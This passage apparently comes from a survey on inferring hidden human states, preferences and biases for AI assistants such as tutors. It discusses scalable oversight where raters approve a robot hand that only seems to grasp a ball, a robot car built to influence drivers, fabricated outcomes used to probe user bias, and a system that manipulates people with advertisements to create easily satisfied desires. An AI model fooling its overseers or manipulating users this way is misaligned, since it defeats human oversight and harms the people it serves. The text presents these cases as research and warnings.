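Every additional type of person can also raise the amount of data needed to learn a good policy. In *RL for Latent MDPs*, Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) analyse a simple version in which each interaction draws one of k hidden types, and the type stays fixed until the interaction ends. One of their motivating examples is serving the user of a web application. They prove that, with S visible states and A actions, a learner in the worst case needs at least on the order of (SA)^k interactions even to approximate the best policy. Ignoring constants, a tutoring assistant with ten visible states and three actions would need 900 interactions for two types and about 24 million for five.

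The worst cases are unusual. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (2024) reviews the construction behind the result, in which there are n equally likely types. Whatever the agent does, exactly one type enters a dead end at each step before the last, so the early outcomes don't show which actions are right.

Kwon and colleagues show that the learner needs only polynomially many interactions when the types behave differently enough and it starts from a good initial estimate. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (2022) reports a similar improvement for bandit tasks. For every pair of types, some action has to produce clearly different results, and each interaction has to be long enough to identify the type. In tutoring, such an action would be a diagnostic exercise that M1 and M2 students answer differently. *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* (2024) gives guarantees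 when the number of types is constant and each interaction has more than twice as many steps as there are types.

These results apply to learning from scratch, and a designer who already knows how M1 and M2 students behave needs less data. The results are still a reason to add few types, and to prefer types that the assistant can tell apart with a question that is practical to ask.

### Distinctions an assistant can ignore

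Yamin and colleagues proved that near-optimal agents must remember certain hidden conditions. They also give a criterion for when an agent can treat two conditions as one. Two conditions are *control-equivalent* if the same actions are near-optimal under both, for every goal and in every visible situation. An agent that has narrowed the possibilities to two such conditions gains almost nothing by finding out which one holds.

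Conditions that fail this test do not always require separate memories, because one action may be good enough in both. If a third explanation earned 0.79 for both M1 and M2, the tutor could give it to all these students and lose only 0.01 compared with a perfect match. The theorem therefore applies only where the two conditions share no good action and any other choice is worse by a definite margin.

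Control equivalence is too weak a criterion for choosing the human state, though. Suppose that students who know the procedure are either careful, and show the warning sign with probability 0.1, or hasty, and show it with probability 0.6. Both kinds need a brief answer, so they are control-equivalent. If 80 per cent are careful, the average probability is 0.2, as before. But if 80 per cent are hasty in the new school, the average rises to 0.5, and a warning sign should multiply the odds of the misconception by only 1.6 instead of 4. A tutor that does not represent haste will overestimate how many students need a full explanation. Haste belongs in the state because it affects how the tutor should interpret the student's work, even though it does not affect the help the student needs.

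Yamin and colleagues tested their theorem in a small maze where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether it has to reach the upper or the lower end, but in half the conditions the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and nothing in the corridor reveals whether they are. Picking an arm at random and sticking with it would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19 per cent of tests, because conflicting training in the two conditions often left it wavering at the fork. Three agents with memory succeeded in 75 to 88 per cent, and a memoryless agent that was told the condition always succeeded. A recurrent agent that was told the condition reached only 78 per cent, so some of the failures among agents with memory probably come from training difficulties rather than missing information.

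The researchers also tried to predict the hidden condition from the agents' internal states. When an agent first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance. After it had entered an arm and come back, they were 97 to 100 per cent accurate for the agents with memory. These agents had to act before they had any information about the condition to remember. Similarly, a tutor may have to set an exercise before it can tell M1 from M2.

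A wider range of goals requires a finer description. Yamin and colleagues prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a rich enough set of test goals, it also approximately determines what each action will do next. A tutor for one kind of exercise can therefore work with a few distinctions, but a general assistant needs something closer to a full model of the person.

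### Models broad enough to contain the true one

A designer who is unsure which distinctions people make can choose a model that allows for many. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when this is safe. They study an AI system that has to infer what a person values from that person's ratings of its behaviour, when the person may be mistaken about what happened. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only in front of it. If the system took into account what they believed, it could treat their approval as evidence that they value grasping.

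A *human belief model* has four parts:

- a set of features that the person cares about, such as whether the hand grasps the ball;
- an *ontology*, which gives the actual strength λ(ξ, ω) of each feature ω in a complete course of events ξ;
- a *feature belief function*, which gives the strength ε(o, ω) that the person believes the feature to have after making the observation o;
- a set of valid reward assignments, which expresses anything known in advance about the person's values.

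If R(ω) is how much the person likes feature ω, the true value of the events and the person's rating are

G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)  and  G_O(o) = Σ_ω ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

Because the same R appears in both, the system can infer R from the ratings and what the person believed, then apply it to what actually happened.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a child, Alice, rates four stories that contain different amounts of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings give four equations, and the four unknowns are how much she likes each feature. The solution is −2, 2, 1 and −1, respectively. With only three stories, the equations no longer determine how much she likes scariness. They determine it again if the system knows in advance that children who like scariness dislike moral lessons to the same degree. The set of valid reward assignments can express this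 kind of knowledge.

Ratings can also fail to rule out a dangerous reward function. Suppose a reviewer rates four pieces of code, one of which has a security vulnerability that the reviewer misses. A reward function that adds a point for every vulnerability fits the ratings as well as the true one, because the reviewer never believed that a vulnerability was present. Lang and Forré define the *ambiguity* of a model as the set of changes in the true values that result from valid changes to R that leave all the ratings the same. A model is *complete* if the only such change is zero. In the code example, adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the reviewer does notice makes the model complete. The reviewer still misses the other vulnerability, but this does no harm as long as the model accounts for the reviewer missing it.

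In practice, nobody knows a person's exact features and beliefs. Lang and Forré therefore say that one model *covers* another if, for every valid reward assignment in the second, the first has a valid one that gives the same true values and ratings. If a model covers the true one and is complete, every reward assignment that fits the ratings gives the correct values, so the designer does not need to know the true model. But a covering model is at least as ambiguous as the true model, so the extra generality may increase the ambiguity.

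In one example, a hand and a button are on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so cannot tell the upper row from the lower one, and cares only about the hand's position relative to the button. A model that treats all positions as distinct but requires equal rewards for mirror images covers the evaluator's true model and has no ambiguity. Without that requirement, the model still covers the true one, but it can raise the reward for pressing the button in one position and lower it by the same amount in the mirror image. This change would not affect the evaluator's ratings, so the ratings cannot rule it out.

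The same trade-off applies to the tutor. A model with separate states M1 and M2 can represent everything that a model with a single M can, since it can give the two states the same behaviour. It can also represent students who need different explanations, which the single-state model cannot. The finer model is safer in this respect, but the designer may not be able to tell from the students' answers how many of them hold each misconception, and would then need more evidence or outside knowledge.

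Lang and Forré's results are purely theoretical. They assume that value is a weighted sum of features and that both the ratings and the covering are exact, so the results don't cover a model that is only nearly right. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as a broad set of features. To imitate what the person believes, one could show the same model only what the person sees, prompt it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe this imitation as the most speculative part of the proposal and have not tested it.

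### People who change during the interaction

A fixed hidden parameter cannot represent someone who changes while working with the assistant. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) lets the parameter change by giving it its own transition probabilities. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) instead detects changes as they happen. Either way, the description stays sufficient only if it includes whatever drives the change.

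Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, divide the human state into a fast part and a slow part. Their robot car repeatedly tries to merge into a lane where a person is driving. The fast part is the driver's current strategy, or how much weight they give to making progress versus avoiding a collision. The slow part is the driver's belief about how assertive or defensive the robot is. A driver who thinks the robot will give way tends towards a more aggressive strategy. The belief affects the driver's actions only through the strategy, and it changes gradually over many encounters.

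In a driving simulator, each of 30 participants encountered each version of the robot 20 times in a row. The cars returned to their starting positions before every encounter, but the drivers kept their beliefs. Against a version that yielded predictably, drivers pushed further ahead over successive encounters. In a model that included only the strategy, the dynamics would appear to change, because the same traffic situation would lead to different driving in the first and twentieth encounters. Once the model includes the belief, the dynamics stay the same, and the difference comes from the starting state, which the robot's earlier behaviour changed.

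To track both parts, the robot keeps 20 candidate beliefs, each with 50 candidate strategies. It weights the strategies by how well they explain the driver's recent actions. It weights the beliefs by the same actions, the gap between the cars, and how fast that gap is closing, since an assertive merge is likely to convince the driver that the robot will not yield.

The evidence that the robot infers real beliefs is weak. The drivers' actions do not uniquely determine both parts of the state, so Mun and colleagues had no true values to check the robot's estimates against. They compared the estimates with labels computed from the recorded drives under the same assumptions as the robot's model, including the same estimate of belief from the distances between the cars. The robot's estimates were close to these labels, but this does not show that the drivers held those beliefs. In separate tests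 with simulated drivers, the true beliefs were known, but the simulated drivers updated them with the same formula that the robot used for its distance-based estimate. Only their strategies departed from the robot's model.

BAIT is also designed to influence people, which is different from helping them. The version that kept drivers uncertain made them yield more often, but their median trust in it was 2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5 for the predictable version and 3 for a version that switched between the two approaches. An assistant that models how its actions change a person's beliefs can use that model to help the person or to influence them, depending on what it is rewarded for.

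Preferences can change too. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They argue from psychology and economics that all of these change over time, partly through using technology. Asking about a preference can also alter it. People are more favourable to a medical treatment, for example, when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If an assistant changes what someone wants, z must include the person's current preferences for the payoffs to remain a fixed function of the state. The designer must also decide whether to judge the help by the person's old or new preferences, which behavioural data cannot settle.

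### A check for shared dynamics

A designer who has records from two groups can test a description of the human state before relying on it. The designer fits the response model on one group, keeps it fixed, and checks how well it predicts the other group's actions at matched histories. Histories match when people have done the same exercises, given the same answers and received the same help.

Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because the starting mix also affects the predictions. In the original tutoring example, a student who has shown one warning sign will show another with probability 0.38 in the old school and 0.71 in the new one, even though the dynamics are identical. The designer should therefore re-estimate only the starting mix, using some of the new students, and test the predictions on the rest. The mix matters less in longer histories. After seven warning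 signs in ten observations, the two probabilities are 0.78 and 0.80.

Some predictions do not depend on the mix of M and K. In two observations, a student shows exactly one warning sign with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 under either M or K, so about 32 per cent of students should do so in any school. If students with the misconception showed the sign with probability 0.3 in the new school, the figure there would be 38 per cent, and records of a few hundred students would usually be enough to detect the difference. The test needs more than one observation per student, because with only one, some mix of M and K would explain any frequency of warning signs from 0.2 to 0.8.

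When the predictions fail, the designer has to find out whether the dynamics have changed or the description is too coarse. One sign of a coarse description is that past behavior still helps predict later behavior among people in the same group. Suppose a separate test has identified the students in M, a label that does not distinguish the two misconceptions. In the old school, these students show a second warning sign with probability 0.83 if they showed a first one and 0.69 if they did not. Under a sufficient description, the two probabilities would be equal. If splitting M removes the difference, and the model then predicts the new school after the designer adjusts only the mix, the old description was too coarse. The designer should choose the split on one part of the data and test it on another, since a model with enough types can fit almost any set of records.

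The check can still miss a change in dynamics. If the warning sign has reversed its meaning and 60 per cent of students hold the misconception, the pattern of signs is exactly what the old response model predicts for a school where 40 per cent hold it. The designer would set the assumed share to 40 per cent, find a perfect fit and keep a tutor that does harm. To detect the reversal, the designer needs other evidence, such as interviews with a sample of students or a record of how well the help worked. Such a record would show the two-observation tutor's brief answers earning 0.2 on average, where the mistaken model predicts 0.8.

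## Checking what a person's behaviour can reveal

If two human states produce the same behaviour, no history separates them, and the assistant keeps its training odds between them however long it watches. After a history h, the odds between states z₁ and z₂ are

P(z₁ | h) / P(z₂ | h) = ρ(z₁)/ρ(z₂) · Π_t [P(u_t | z₁, h_t) / P(u_t | z₂, h_t)]

where u_t is the person's action at step t and h_t is everything the assistant observed before it. (The formula assumes that the human state affects what the assistant sees only through the person's actions.) If every action is equally probable in both states, each factor in the product is 1 and only the training odds remain.

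When two states produce the same behaviour, more observations can't correct for a new starting distribution, which is a problem unless both states call for the same help. If students with misconceptions M1 and M2 always behaved alike, for example, the tutor's regret of 0.72 in the school where their proportions were reversed would be the same after a thousand exercises. When behaviour differs between the states, evidence eventually outweighs the old mix, as it did for the tutor with ten observations.

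Whether two states are *identifiable* also depends on what the assistant does. Students in M1 and M2 both rewrite 5 − x as x − 5. But when asked to swap the terms of 5 + x, M1 students change both signs and write −x − 5, while M2 students correctly write x + 5. A tutor that sets only subtractions will never tell the two states apart. A designer therefore has to check that some available action would separate the states and that the policy will take it.

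A small difference in behaviour may be little more useful than none. Suppose the warning sign appeared with probability 0.55 if the student had the misconception and 0.45 if the student knew the procedure, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Each sign would multiply the odds by only 1.22. Starting from training odds of 1 to 9, the tutor would need to see eight more warning signs than clean observations to justify a full explanation. With a student who had the misconception, reaching that lead would take about 80 observations on average.

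### Different rewards behind the same choices

Researchers have studied this problem most closely for goals. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys work in economics and machine learning on inferring what people want from sequences of choices. In both fields, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward functions each kind of data cannot distinguish, even in unlimited amounts. It also examines whether this ambiguity matters for a given use. If every reward function that fits the data leads to the same best policy, a designer who only wants that policy can ignore the ambiguity.

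Two kinds of change to a reward function are especially hard to detect. *Potential shaping* replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. Imagine someone walking home who gets a bonus for every step closer and pays it back for every step away. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the same total on every route home, so they don't affect which route is best.

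The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call *S′-redistribution*, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a button in a tutoring program gives an algebra puzzle or a geometry puzzle with equal probability, and a student's choices show that pressing it is worth 5 to her. She would make the same choices whether she valued each puzzle at 5 or valued algebra at 0 and geometry at 10.

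Imperfect choice is often modelled as *Boltzmann rationality*, in which a person can take any action but takes better ones exponentially more often. Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of such a person determines the reward function up to exactly these two changes. A person who always chose optimally would reveal less, because their choices would show which action is best but not by how much. If people compare short pieces of behaviour and make more mistakes when the pieces are close in value, unlimited comparisons reveal the reward of every possible transition, whereas comparisons without mistakes reveal only an order. These results depend heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed form.

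If the dynamics stay the same, most of this ambiguity doesn't prevent the assistant from computing an optimal policy, although comparisons without mistakes may not provide enough information to do so. A new starting distribution can still cause errors, because records of behaviour contain no information about rewards in situations that nobody could reach from the training starts. If people using the assistant begin in such situations, it has to rely on a learned reward that is only a guess there.

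Changed dynamics are a worse problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function can fit the training data perfectly and still assign any values to the actions whose consequences have changed. If a new version of the program makes the button give only algebra, the student may value it at 5 or at 0. The proof assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

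Rewards inferred from people's behaviour can be useful in situations similar to those in the training data. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences that Google Maps researchers fitted to 110 million trips. The model improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent on journeys like those in the data.

### Why goals and mistakes are hard to separate

All these results assume that the observer knows how the person turns a reward into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume it knows π exactly for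 every situation the person could face.

Even then, every reward function fits, because for any R some planner turns it into π. The person may want nothing and act by reflex, want to do exactly what they do at each moment, or want the opposite and always choose the worst action. Any sensible explanation (p, R) also has a counterpart in which the person wants −R and their planner reverses the sign of the reward before using it. For example, a student who practises every day and slowly improves may want to learn algebra and be fairly good at learning, or may want to fail and be fairly bad at failing.

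Assuming that simpler explanations are more likely does not rule out the three crude ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces p and R needs one more step to produce π, by applying p to R, and a few more after that to produce the three crude explanations. Their programs are therefore almost as short as the shortest program for any explanation.

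The sensible explanation is probably longer, since it has to give the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim that it is longer as a conjecture, with qualitative arguments. Critics can also object that the same reasoning seems to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions, though physicists separate the two all the time.

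The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture. Adding two minus signs makes the program only slightly longer, however long the sensible explanation is, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer R to −R. But both results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls. She loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice may want money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be convinced by his confidence that he will. The call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. Reading the procedure in Alice's head might show whether it used the cards or Bob's manner, but only if we knew what its internal variables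 stood for.

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they cannot have learned from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### What assumptions, new situations and questions add

A designer can supply such assumptions directly. The standard model in both of the fields that Rawat and Rust survey makes choice probabilities a softmax, so that each action's probability grows exponentially with its value. Suppose that this model is correct, that the designer knows γ and the parameter β (how consistently the person picks better actions), and that one action a₀, such as doing nothing, is worth zero in every state. The frequency of a₀ then determines the value V of each state to the person, and the frequencies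 of the other actions determine their average rewards:

V(s) = γ · E[V(s′) | s, a₀] − (1/β) · log π(a₀ | s)

R(s, a) = V(s) + (1/β) · log π(a | s) − γ · E[V(s′) | s, a]

The first equation has a unique solution because γ is below 1, so the reward is exact, but it is only as trustworthy as the model's assumptions. People who repeat the same mistake do not fit the model, and an observer using it will conclude that they want the result of the mistake.

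A person's bias can even help an observer who knows about it to infer what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a person near a hole. A rational person walks away from it whatever they want. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so their direction shows what they want. Other assumptions are more detailed, such as a model of a person's memory limits that the assistant tracks with a particle filter.

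A designer who does not know the bias can try to learn it, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) proposes, but must start from some assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in a method that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes. That starting point rules out the student who is trying to fail.

The person may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) points out that much earlier work treats a person's policy as fixed. A beginner's early choices can reflect ignorance of the options rather than a preference among them, so an assistant that relies fully on those choices may misread what the beginner wants.

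Watching people in more varied situations helps when the planner is known. If the student sometimes gets a button that gives algebra nine times in ten, her choices will show how much she values algebra and geometry separately. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities. When the planner is unknown, though, variety cannot distinguish a person who wants R from one who wants −R but whose planner reverses it, because the two act the same way in every environment.

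An assistant can also plan for the ambiguity that remains. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies AI agents whose model of the world an observer cannot fully determine. It works out which actions an agent might take under changed conditions, without choosing a single model that fits the observed behaviour. A tutor could similarly choose help that is acceptable for every hidden state consistent with the student's past behaviour.

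An assistant can also learn from a person's answers to questions. Asking "Why did you change the sign there?" can distinguish between students whose written work is identical. But an answer is also an action, and the assistant needs a response model to interpret it, because a student may repeat a textbook rule without having used it or invent a reason afterwards. People who know that the assistant is trying to learn their goals may also choose actions that communicate those goals, and assistance games take this into account.

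### A user who learns from distorted outcomes

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example of a bias that an observer cannot detect by watching. The user faces a bandit task in which each option k succeeds with an unknown probability μ_k, and updates a belief about each probability by Bayes' rule. The user chooses by Thompson sampling, which means drawing one success rate for each option from these beliefs and taking the option with the highest draw. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes.

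A biased user reasons just as well as an unbiased one, but from outcomes they have misperceived. With a *static* bias, the user perceives a real success as a success with probability u and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever they expected. The user therefore perceives option k to succeed at the rate

ν_k = u · μ_k + v · (1 − μ_k)

An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the rates ν_k makes the same choices with the same probabilities as the biased user. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability in the first round. If they choose option k, each records a success with probability ν_k, so their updated beliefs have the same distribution. Their next choices therefore do too, and the same argument applies to every later round.

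Suppose u is 1 and v is 0.5, so the user notices every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes. If two options really succeed at rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the user sees rates of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 and 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. However many choices we observe, we cannot tell this user from an unbiased one whose options succeed at rates of 0.7 and 0.8.

This ambiguity is harmless if the assistant only has to say which of the two options is better, because the second is better in both cases. It matters if the assistant can move the user permanently to a third option that succeeds at a rate of 0.7. A biased user who has settled on the second option would gain 0.1 per round from the move, and an unbiased one would lose 0.1. If 10 per cent of users in training are biased, the best policy is to move no one, which has a regret of 0.01 per round. If 60 per cent of users are biased after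 deployment, the same policy has a regret of 0.06, and observing users for longer cannot reduce it.

Other static biases affect even the choice between the original options. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the true rates of 0.4 and 0.6 look like 0.6 and 0.5, so the user comes to prefer the worse option. If an unbiased user made the same choices, the option they came to prefer would be the better one.

Biechy and colleagues confirmed the equivalence in simulations. They trained gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression to recognise biased users from histories of up to 800 choices, and also estimated the accuracy of the best possible rule. All three stayed at chance level, with an accuracy of 0.500, and the observer's posterior never moved from its prior. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart, so the difficulty comes from not knowing the environment. An assistant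 that can see how well each option really works can overcome it.

Their second type of bias, a model of confirmation bias, depends on what the user believes. The more confident users are that an option will succeed, the more likely they are to perceive its failures as successes. An early run of apparent successes can trap a user by raising confidence, which hides later failures and raises confidence further. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the starting beliefs, such a user has a positive probability of choosing a worse option forever. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased users after 1,000 rounds.

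### Forcing a difference

To expose confirmation bias, Biechy and colleagues let the observer make an option fail. Suppose the user's belief about an option is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so they expect it to succeed with probability 0.83. The observer then makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user would then expect it to succeed with probability 5/22, or 0.23, and would usually turn to another option. A user who perceives all those failures as successes would expect a success probability of 21/22, or 0.95, and keep choosing it.

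The researchers simulated two versions of this test. In the forced version, the observer makes the user keep choosing the option and causes it to fail. In the unforced version, the user chooses freely, and the observer causes a failure only when the user picks that option. They ran each test until the observer could identify the user's type with 95 per cent accuracy when both types were equally common. The forced version took 16 rounds, and they proved that 260 rounds are always enough for it. The unforced version took 27 rounds but caused fewer failures for unbiased users, about 10 on average instead of 16, because they soon stopped choosing the option.

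These figures are for a strong bias. With a much weaker bias, the forced test still reached the target in about 24 rounds, but the unforced test had not reached it after 600.

The test can fail completely for a static bias. If v is 0, the user perceives every failure correctly but misses some successes. A failure that the observer causes then looks the same to the biased user as to the matching unbiased one, so the two keep behaving identically.

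In the earlier example, v is 0.5, so the equivalence breaks. If the biased user started from the same belief and perceived eight of the 16 failures as successes, they would expect a success rate of 13/22, or 0.59, instead of 0.23. The difference is promising, but Biechy and colleagues have no general result on how well this or any other intervention identifies static biases with v above 0. They also leave open whether watching the user without intervening could reveal a belief-dependent bias, since their proof of equivalence covers only static biases.

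A small language model, Qwen3-4B, then replaced the ideal observer. With only the users' choices as input, its accuracy was between 0.488 and 0.507. When the input also included a log of the interventions, its accuracy rose to 0.68 in the forced test and 0.55 in the unforced one. Its confidence scores separated the two types of user better than its yes-or-no answers did, because it put the cutoff between the types in the wrong place. In the forced test, it gave a random biased user a higher score than a random unbiased user up to 92 per cent of the time.

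In another experiment, Qwen3-4B played the user. It sometimes reported a failure as a success, and did so more often when its stated confidence in the option was higher, in up to 35 per cent of cases. This resembles the bias in the theory, but Biechy and colleagues did not test human users, whose biases may be weaker, change over time or take another form.

### Probing without deceiving people

Biechy and colleagues do not recommend their test for real use. They warn that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, damage their trust or drive them away. They say designers should strictly prohibit fabricated outcomes and study such biases in low-stakes settings, with participants' consent and counter-evidence they can check. Identifying a bias does not correct it, and a user who seems stubborn may be right.

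If a tutor marked correct answers wrong to see whether a student would give up, it would harm the student's learning during the test and could leave the student with a new misconception. It would also lose the student's trust in its marking, and all its later help depends on that trust.

Armstrong and Mindermann identify another danger when an assistant can change the person it is trying to understand. A system might show someone manipulative advertisements, see them buy the product and infer that they already wanted it. If the system assigns even a small probability to that conclusion, its expected reward may be higher if it creates a desire that is easy to satisfy. An assistant that probes people therefore needs limits on what it may do to them, as well as a reward for learning about them.

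An assistant can often get the same information from honest probes. The exercise with 5 + x distinguishes M1 from M2 without misleading anyone. In the three-option example, the assistant could let the user try the third option and then go back or stay. A biased user would perceive its success rate as 0.85 and tend to stay, while an unbiased user would perceive it as 0.7 and tend to return to the option that succeeds at a rate of 0.8. The trial is informative because the assistant knows the third option's true success rate, so it cannot attribute the user's choice to an unknown environment. However, the perceived rates are close, so the assistant could need many rounds to tell whether the user is biased.

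People can also correct what an assistant has inferred about them. In *ToM4AI 2026*, proceedings edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, an agent that introduces students to one another on an online master's course. It has served over 11,000 users, who have often asked it to change what it had recorded about them. For example, SAMI might list a student as living in Seoul because she mentioned being born there. In the design Kim and colleagues propose, she could tell SAMI that she lives in Atlanta, and it would trace the error, correct the record and explain what it changed. This works well for facts people know about themselves, but it is less useful for misconceptions and biases, since people who could report those accurately would usually have corrected them already.

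### When a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking if the improvement in help that it is expected to bring exceeds its cost. Let b be the posterior before the question, y an answer and u(z, a) the payoff of action a in state z. The value of the question is

Σ_y P(y) · max_a Σ_z b(z | y) · u(z, a) − max_a Σ_z b(z) · u(z, a)

The first term is the expected payoff if the assistant chooses how to help after hearing the answer, and the second is the expected payoff if it chooses now. The cost includes the person's time, effort and annoyance, and it applies to everyone the assistant asks, even those who would have received the right help anyway.

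Suppose the tutor knows that a student is in M1 or M2. In the training mix, nine in ten such students are in M1, so explaining M1 without asking scores 0.72. The exercise with 5 + x reveals the state and raises the score to 0.80. If setting the exercise takes 0.10 off the score, the tutor should skip it, because the gain is only 0.08.

A question may be useless if its answers are unreliable. If a student's answer points to the right misconception only 80 per cent of the time, M1 still has a probability of 0.69 after an answer that points to M2, so the tutor would explain M1 whatever the student said.

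These calculations use the training mix. If the proportions were reversed, the exercise would raise the tutor's payoff from 0.08 to 0.80. But a tutor that knew the new mix would not need the exercise either, because it could explain M2 to everyone and earn 0.72. The exercise is valuable mainly when the designer does not know which mix to expect. If both mixes seem equally likely, M1 has a probability of one half and either explanation earns 0.40. The exercise then adds 0.40, four times the penalty for using it.

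The tutor could set the exercise for only the first 20 students with either misconception and use the results to estimate the new mix. If the mix has not changed, this reduces the total payoff by a net 0.02 per student, or 0.4 in total. If the mix has reversed, the tutor can switch to explaining M2, which raises its average payoff for each later student from 0.08 to 0.72 without setting the exercise again.

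## Collecting training data that covers the new starting states

An AI tutor's training data have to cover the starting states that will occur in use, the histories that the tutor's own actions will lead to, and the tutor actions worth comparing at each of those histories.

### Starting states, histories and actions

Suppose a designer has records of 1,000 lessons by experienced human tutors. Half of the students hold the misconception (M) and half know the procedure (K), so neither state can be more than twice as common in a new group of students as in training. The tutors recognise the misconception at once. They give every student in M a full explanation and every student in K a brief answer.

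These records cover the starting states, but they contain no examples of a student in M who has received a brief answer. A tutor trained on them will sometimes give such a student a brief answer by mistake, and the records don't cover what happens next. The student may thank the tutor and apply the wrong rule again on the next line, and nothing in the data shows that an explanation is now overdue.

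Data can also include a history without including the actions worth comparing at that point. Suppose a different group of tutors answer everyone briefly and give a full explanation to anyone who repeats the mistake. Their records include students for whom the brief answer failed, but all of those students then got a full explanation, so the designer cannot learn from the records whether a worked example would help them more. The data need only include actions that a sensible policy might choose.

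Different kinds of gaps in the training data can make each other worse. Suwandi proves that, in the worst case, a predictor's error can grow by a factor as large as the policy's density ratio divided by the state's share of the training data. If a state makes up 1 per cent of the data and the policy reaches some sequence of actions 20 times as often as the data do, the factor can be 2,000. But when nothing before a prediction reveals the state, the factor depends only on the density ratio.

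When recordings leave out the person's actions, a learning algorithm also cannot distinguish what the person controlled from what would have happened anyway. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2025), in *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets*, review a proof that good coverage of the hidden states does not generally solve this problem. They show that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm can learn the distinction from videos of two agents that behave differently enough in every state. Whatever the agents control then changes differently in the two sets of videos, while the background changes in the same way. They tested the method only on a toy example.

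### How many interactions are enough

If a starting state makes up a share q of interactions, it is absent from n independent interactions with probability (1 − q)^n. A state with a 1 per cent share is absent from 100 interactions with probability 0.37 and from 300 with probability 0.05. About 3/q interactions are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a state at least once.

Covering several rare states takes more data than covering one. If ten states each make up 1 per cent of interactions, a sample of 300 interactions has a 0.40 probability of missing at least one state. Reducing that probability to 0.05 takes about 530 interactions.

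The interactions also have to be independent. If 300 lessons come from 30 students who each took ten, and each student's misconceptions last through all ten, the designer has only 30 independent draws of the starting state. The chance of missing a misconception that 1 per cent of students hold is then 0.74.

Seeing a state once is rarely enough to learn how to help. A designer who wants about 50 examples of a state that occurs in 1 per cent of interactions needs 5,000 interactions. If the tutors also try a worked example in only 5 per cent of lessons, independently of the student's state, the two occur together in 0.05 per cent of lessons. The designer then needs about 6,000 lessons for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the combination even once.

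### Oversampling rare states

The designer can include more students who are in rare states instead of collecting thousands of ordinary lessons. Since z is hidden, this requires some way of finding those students, such as a separate diagnostic test. In a simulator, the designer can set z directly.

Oversampling changes the policy's implicit prior. Suppose M makes up 1 per cent of cases in use, but the designer raises it to 50 per cent of the training data. A tutor that makes one observation will then give a full explanation after a single warning sign. In use, it scores 0.917 on average, compared with 0.990 for a tutor that always answers briefly. The oversampled tutor does much better with the few students who have the misconception, but it gives needless explanations to a fifth of the other students.

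The designer can keep the extra examples and restore the intended prior by weighting them. Each training example gets the weight

w(z) = ρ_target(z) / ρ_data(z)

where ρ_data is the mix in the data and ρ_target is the mix that the policy should assume. Here the weights are 0.02 for M and 1.98 for K. A policy that is optimal under these weights explains only when warning signs outnumber clean observations by at least three.

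With such small weights, mistakes on students in M hardly affect the training loss, so a network may not learn to help them well, even with plenty of examples. When the future mix is uncertain, a designer may prefer to set ρ_target between the expected mix and an equal one.

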